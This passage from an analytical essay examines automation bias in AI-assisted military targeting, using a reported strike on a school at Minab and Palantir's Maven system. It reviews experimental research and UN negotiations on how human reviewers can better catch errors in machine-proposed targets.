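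It is unclear from the published accounts how the rejected warnings fit with the expectation that Maven would raise the alarm. The officers who saw the flags may not have been the ones who trusted Maven, or the flags may not have carried over from the databases into Maven.

### The human checks

Several people should have looked at the target after the software did. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders on the usual procedure for a target selected in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. An anomaly would normally prompt closer analysis of the target with computer vision. This account of the usual procedure doesn't show whether it was followed in this case.

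US doctrine also provides for optional target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence behind a target, any new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that omitting it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, but the inquiry has raised questions about whether commanders followed the procedures. Vetting would have added little if reviewers checked the school against the same old record and imagery, as happened in the Belgrade embassy bombing.

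After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that map the civilian surroundings of a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had since dismantled most of them, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the school, which officials blamed on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. These reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake.

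### People, data or software

Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of the CIA, takes a similar view in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He accepts that AI helped with the targeting but believes that a human made the final decision. This view has considerable merit, because the false label was older than the software and staff had several years to correct it. NATO also bombed the wrong building in Belgrade in 1999 without any AI.

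Every decision-support system leaves the final decision to a person. That establishes who was responsible, but very little about whether that person had a realistic chance to notice the error. The same bad record would have done less damage in a slower process if some of the extra hours had gone into looking at the site, but it is unknown whether they would have been used that way. Speed was also the point of using the software, and it was officials who ordered an assault on more than 1,000 targets in a day. On the present evidence, the stale record was the necessary cause, and haste removed the chances to catch it. Maven contributed by making that haste possible and perhaps by giving some users false reassurance.

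Independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the strike's intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the nearby base. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. In passages that the Los Angeles Times quotes, they also concluded that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

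The report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the replies reported, neither gave a different account of how the school became a target. The UN finding about the point of impact supports the officials' story in one respect, since a wrong label on the building would produce that result.

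### What Central Command changed

Palantir has since added the function that some staff had assumed Maven already had. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-review the intelligence underlying a target for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it has already caught some anomalies.

Bloomberg reported the wider changes the next day, as summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, some of which help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also used more open-source intelligence in targeting to better understand civilian activity near a target, and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

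The new check is the closest publicly reported equivalent to an invalid-target alert in operational use. The open-source material is probably its most valuable part, because it is independent of the official record and can contradict it.

Two of Maven's limits bear directly on what went wrong at Minab. It cannot correct the authoritative databases, so unless someone else fixes the record, a caught error may return the next time staff draw up a list. It also cannot remove a target. Pentagon officials present this as a safeguard because it keeps people in control of strikes, but it also allows a hurried commander to disregard the new alerts, as others reportedly disregarded the old ones. Staff who wrongly expected Maven to catch stale data in February now have better reason to expect it, so they may be less likely than before to catch any error it misses.

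No one has published how many anomalies the check has found, how many were real, or how many invalid targets it has missed. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence will lead to deadly mistakes.

### Why cases cannot show how often alerts help

A single well-documented case can prove that a mechanism exists. Flight 655 shows that correct data aboard a ship may not reach the person who decides, and the Tornado case shows that a trained crew may fire on a false classification. Cases also reveal causes that experiments exclude by design. A laboratory study that shows every alert on the participant's screen could not have revealed that a warning can go undelivered because it is in an unconnected tool.

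Investigations do not show how often warnings fail, because they begin only after people have been killed. Take the hypothetical alert that flags 18 of 20 invalid targets, and suppose that officers always obey it. The force strikes the other two, and investigators find that the alert gave no warning before either strike. Nobody investigates the 18 strikes that were prevented, so someone who read only the investigations would conclude that the alert never works.

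Reports of success are also one-sided. The anomalies that Maven has caught since the strike may include schools that would otherwise have been hit, or mistakes that a reviewer would have found the next morning. Readers cannot calculate the hit rate from a list of catches without also knowing the number of false alarms and misses.

Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. The analyst's 2019 remark stands out now because of what happened to the building. Nobody has said how many other remarks those tools contain, or how many of them concern new fences and entrances that turned out to mean nothing. If there are tens of thousands, connecting the tools to the targeting database would have shown a commander this one among many others, and its effect would have depended on whether anyone had the time and inclination to read it.

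## Conditions under which a decision aid improves human judgement

Experiments can show whether an aid helps overall, provided they compare people who have it with people who don't. Investigations of failed strikes cannot show this. Also testing the aid on its own shows whether the person adds anything.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an aid did better than about 74% of people without one. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

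The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people used an AI that was 73% accurate on several tasks. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

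If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. With the AI's help, people achieved most of the possible gain on the birds but did worse than the AI alone on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This is a reason for a targeting force to keep its reviewers skilled at judging targets without the software, even as the software improves.

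The pattern has held in newer work on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract their results, and had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by late October. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

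Neither average predicts how a particular targeting system will perform, because results varied widely between experiments. The 2026 analysis also excludes rule-based aids and experiments with a simulated AI, which rules out most of the work on gauges, aircraft and robots. The 2024 analysis is closer to targeting in one respect, because a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output in more than 95% of its human–AI systems. When the task was to choose between fixed options, as in approving or rejecting a strike, the human and AI together performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

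Vaccaro and colleagues accept a person working alone as a fair benchmark where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Targeting with a decision-support system is such a case. Comparing the reviewed decisions with the machine's unreviewed proposals is still useful because it shows whether review removes more mistakes than it adds. Either comparison has to count invalid targets struck and valid targets lost separately, which an average performance score does not do.

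### Information or recommendations

An aid can present only the evidence, or it can also propose an action. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared the two in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. In a "sensor to shooter" simulation, eighteen participants had to decide which enemy unit to engage and with which friendly unit. An information aid gave facts about the possible pairings, and three decision aids went further by ranking or recommending them. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

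When the aids were right, participants decided faster than without them. When an 80% reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more with each of the three decision aids than with the information aid. When a 60% reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell whether the aid gave information or recommendations.

The first result probably occurred because people who receive only information still have to compare the options, and may notice that something is wrong. The second result illustrates that someone can reason correctly from a wrong fact and still reach the wrong answer. The experiment had only 18 participants and no civilians in the scenario, so it is weak evidence for a rule about invalid targets. Wrong recommendations also hurt pilots' performance more than wrong reports did in the icing experiment, but Manzey's students followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with all three of his aids.

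Based on such findings, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) recommends automating the gathering and display of information heavily, but decisions only moderately unless the automation is fully reliable. Information aids can also fail, however. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect.

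For the lorry on the village road, the rule would let the operator see the video, the date of the last review and any record of water deliveries, but not a recommended aircraft. This should reduce wrongful strikes. These experiments give no evidence that it would stop operators from rejecting good targets, and it would lose some of the time that a recommendation saves.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI may improve judgement more than changing the display. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better relative to both people alone and the better of the two working alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This association doesn't establish a cause, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance. Still, the approach suits targeting, because software can compare thousands of records with recent images, as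 Maven now does in a limited way, while a person examines the discrepancies rather than giving a second opinion on the same question.

### Time and means to check

A good check is the only remedy that can reduce both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, because the operator can use it to find out which advice is right. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, proposes that the difficulty of checking explains much of the variation in automation bias. When operators must hold several facts in mind and combine them to check an answer, they are more tempted to accept the machine's.

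The direct evidence for this is modest. The students Manzey tested checked only slightly less when checking was more laborious, and some who made every check did not take in what they saw. More promisingly, the students Skitka tested showed almost no average preference for the computer in the engine scenarios, where they had to state what each source showed before choosing. A targeting procedure could similarly require the operator to record what the latest image shows, not just tick a box to confirm opening it. However, the engine scenarios were imaginary, and no experiment has isolated the effect of stating the evidence aloud.

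The pace of work limits what any procedure can achieve. In the invented list of 1,000 proposed targets, 20 are invalid. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds per target. If a proper check takes ten minutes and is always correct, the reviewer can check only 48 targets. Choosing those 48 at random from the whole list would catch about one invalid target, while choosing them at random from the 67 that the alert flagged would catch about 13.

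Even then, the force would strike about seven invalid targets if it approved everything the reviewer had not checked. Checking all 67 flagged targets would take just over 11 hours and leave only the two invalid targets that the alert had missed. An alert helps a reviewer use limited time better, but someone still has to provide enough time for the checks or hold the unchecked strikes.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

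Once people have seen a machine's recommendation, they may look for evidence that supports it. Asking for their own judgement first should prevent this. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. The radiologists sometimes recorded provisional findings from an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings, and at other times saw the AI's findings immediately.

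Radiologists who committed to their own judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They therefore accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its correct ones. The procedure made them rely on the AI less, but it did not make them better at telling when the AI was wrong.

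*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the same idea alongside two other ways to slow people down. The 199 participants had to change the ingredients of meals with an AI's help. Some answered before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. A tired targeting officer might well try to get around such a delay.

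Committing first is also a weak defence when the evidence is poor. Holbrook's participants answered before the robot spoke, and still abandoned about half of their right answers when it contradicted them. (There was no group that heard the robot first, so they might have deferred even more without the initial answer.)

In targeting, the operator usually sees an object because the machine has proposed it. The operator can still make a blind judgement by identifying a vehicle on the screen before seeing the machine's label. This is hardly possible when the case for a strike is a score derived from phone records, because the operator has nothing to judge independently. If each blind judgement took one minute, reviewing 1,000 proposals would take almost 17 hours longer.

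Having reviewers record a judgement before they see an alert may be worth the extra effort on a sample of cases. A force can use these judgements to measure how many invalid targets its reviewers catch without help, and it needs that figure to tell whether an alert has made them better or worse.

### Practice with a machine that fails

Seeing an aid fail affects users more than being told that it can. In Manzey's second experiment, students who had seen an early failure were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later. Chance alone would produce a difference this large or larger about one time in 20, so the result needs support from other studies.

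For *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 participants on a simulation and exposed some of them to rare failures of the decision aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but still incompletely. The researchers concluded that such training might not be enough to remove the risk of over-reliance on the aid.

Teaching people about automation bias has a narrower benefit. In Skitka's comparison of students working alone and in pairs, students trained about the bias made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. The training may have taught them to question the machine's instructions, which would not help when the machine gave none. Targeting staff would therefore need practice with invalid targets that raise no alert, as well as with false labels and bad recommendations.

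Trainees won't see enough failures in ordinary practice. If an aid makes a mistake in 2% of cases, a trainee who works through 100 cases has a 13% chance of seeing no mistakes. Instructors can add more, but a trainee who sees the aid fail half the time may learn to distrust a system that is usually right. The cadets in the Australian experiment reacted similarly to frequent errors and stopped relying on the labels. Instructors could avoid some of this distrust by telling trainees that they have added failures and what the actual error rate is.

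Training adds little time during operations beyond the extra checks it encourages. In these experiments, trained people accepted wrong advice less often. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether training also makes people reject good advice, and they tested people within hours or weeks of training, not after months of uneventful work.

### Accountability for accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students the same kind of cockpit task as before. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than students who weren't. Accountability therefore reduced omission errors, which training about the bias had not done. The accountable students probably had less attention left for other tasks, because they would have been watching the gauges more closely.

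In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots from outside made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps the pilots already felt as responsible as they were going to, so a researcher's instructions added nothing. Careful pilots may also be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

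According to Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, people think more carefully if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose view they don't know and who cares about accuracy and sound reasoning. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to shift towards it. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they defend what they have already done.

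A targeting officer usually knows what the commander wants, so having to explain decisions to a commander who is pressing for 1,000 strikes in a day may encourage the officer to approve strikes rather than check them carefully. Feedback can have the same effect, because everyone will notice a launcher that escapes and fires, while a struck water tanker may be recorded as a destroyed launcher. Holding officers accountable for accuracy requires someone to find out afterwards what each strike hit, even when nobody has complained.

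### Who should have to give a reason?

A force could require operators to write a justification whenever they override an alert. Hospitals have tested something close to this. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to work with or without an alert that warned against prescribing two dangerously interacting drugs and was very hard to bypass. Clinicians dropped the order in 57% of cases when the alert appeared and in 13.5% of comparable cases without it.

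The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Making a warning harder to override thus led people to reject fewer good warnings but accept more bad ones. This trade-off may be better in targeting, where the law favours holding fire in cases of doubt, but a delay can also lead to deaths if the target is a launcher preparing to fire.

With the invented alert, the rule would add little work. If the reviewer rejected all 49 false alarms and spent five minutes explaining each rejection, that would take about four hours per 1,000 proposals. But the rule adds no check on the 933 targets with no alert. It could even make approving them riskier, because that would become the only decision that needed no explanation.

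A rule that operators must justify any departure from the machine's advice would protect civilians when the advice is a warning, but endanger them when it is a recommendation to strike. With a strike recommendation, an officer who doubts the target has to write a justification, while an officer who agrees does not. A force should not require officers to justify rejecting a recommendation to strike.

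The opposite proposal is to require a reason for every approval. This covers targets without an alert, and it adds the work to the decision that can't be undone. But at five minutes each, 980 approvals would take about 82 hours. Under that pressure, people would probably paste in standard phrases or copy the machine's own description of the target. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take about eight hours, which is more realistic but leaves time to write only one or two facts.

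Those facts could still be useful if they came from outside the system that proposed the target. The officer could record what a recent image shows, when it was taken, and who looked at it. At Minab, an officer who had to record this would have needed to open an image in which the school's play markings were visible. Approval without an alert could require that short entry, and approval against an alert could require a fuller one, perhaps with more detail for stronger warnings.

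No published experiment seems to have compared these two rules in targeting. The accountability studies offer some support for requiring people to justify approvals, provided they know about the requirement beforehand and their justifications are reviewed by someone with no stake in the number of strikes. This requirement would probably lead officers to reject more valid targets, because some will want to avoid the work of justifying an approval.

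### Explanations that people can check

An explanation may not help people judge whether the machine is right, though designers often hope it will. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI did alone, but adding explanations brought no further gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The same happened in the used-car experiment, and the explanations that closed the gap between human and machine sources for Israeli personnel may have worked this way too.

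The pooled evidence on explanations is inconsistent. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This could be because generative AI gives better explanations. It could equally be because explanations make people agree with an AI that is usually right, which raises average performance even if they become worse at catching its mistakes.

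*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) suggests that explanations help people reject wrong AI answers when they make those answers easier to check. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, showing the AI's proposed route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, because they could see where the route ran through a wall. Explanations that took more effort to use helped less. Paying people more for right answers also made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

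A useful explanation lets the operator check the aid's answer faster than they could work it out from scratch. If an alert reads "water tanker, 82% confidence", the operator can only choose whether to believe it. If it shows a clip from an hour earlier of people filling buckets at the same lorry, the operator can judge the evidence in a few seconds. Such explanations can reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. However, a target's status often isn't visible. An explanation that lists a man's contacts and movements may be clear and still leave the officer unable to tell whether he is a fighter.

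### What official rules ask for

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and training and doctrine that explain what a system can and cannot do. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it is less clear whether it covers a planning platform such as Maven, which does not itself fire weapons.

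The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems and mentions automation bias by name. States that endorse it undertake to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' capabilities and limits. This training is meant to help them make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration also has provisions on design and testing.

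A United Nations group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Its December working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), recommends that states "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but does not specify how. Separate clauses recommend training, guidance and understandable interfaces. *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that some participants wanted to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots regards automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control.

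Delegates argued over the clause in the final session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. The US delegation called automation bias fundamentally a challenge for personnel and wanted to move it to the measures on responsibility and accountability. It also proposed limiting the clause to bias that may increase the risk of harm to civilians, and objected to the wording "prevent" and "as much as possible". Türkiye accepted the clause as it stood. Another United Nations transcript records that the chair presented a revised draft later that week. His list of main changes did not include the clauses on bias, and Armenia welcomed the new draft's safeguards on bias.

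The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the agreed elements included a broad range of measures to reduce risk, while Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes. On 21 November, after that conference, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that states had agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. The states left open whether it will be legally binding.

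Even a binding agreement might not apply to the decisions discussed here. The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system in which a person approves each strike seems to fall outside that description, although a tendency to approve the machine's choices causes harm in such systems.

### Does the evidence justify the emphasis on training?

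These rules are right to include training, but the evidence supports a more specific kind than they describe. Practice in which the aid sometimes failed made people check more and probably made them accept fewer wrong diagnoses. Explaining a system's limits has helped less consistently. Telling people about a tracker's delay did not stop them from shooting unmarked friendly soldiers, though telling people how reliable a rifle aid was did help. The West Point cadets' better results may owe as much to skill at the task as to training. A force could satisfy the Political Declaration's clause with a lecture on how the software works, but nobody has shown that such a lecture prevents wrongful strikes.

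Automation bias is a challenge for designers as well as for personnel, though the US delegation attributed it only to personnel. In Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's simulation, the same people made more mistakes with one kind of aid than with another. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue that safe use depends on both the AI system and the people operating it. The delegation wanted to place the clause under the heading of accountability, which did reduce both omission and commission errors among students. But those students were made accountable for accuracy before they decided. The UN draft mostly concerns responsibility for violations of the law, which investigators usually establish after people have died.

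The December draft recommends limiting the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. This provision may matter more for automation bias than the clause that mentions the bias by name. For a decision-support system, the equivalent would be a limit on how many proposals each reviewer handles in a shift. This would give reviewers time to check proposals, which training cannot do. It would also slow the force down, so an army that bought the software for its speed has a reason to prefer training.

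The draft's provision on testing recommends realistic simulations so that people understand the weapon's capabilities and effects, but it does not mention measuring how often operators catch the weapon's mistakes. Armies could put targets known to be invalid into exercises and compare how often operators catch them with and without the aid. They would then know whether their training worked, and whether a new display or a slower pace would have prevented more errors for the same cost.
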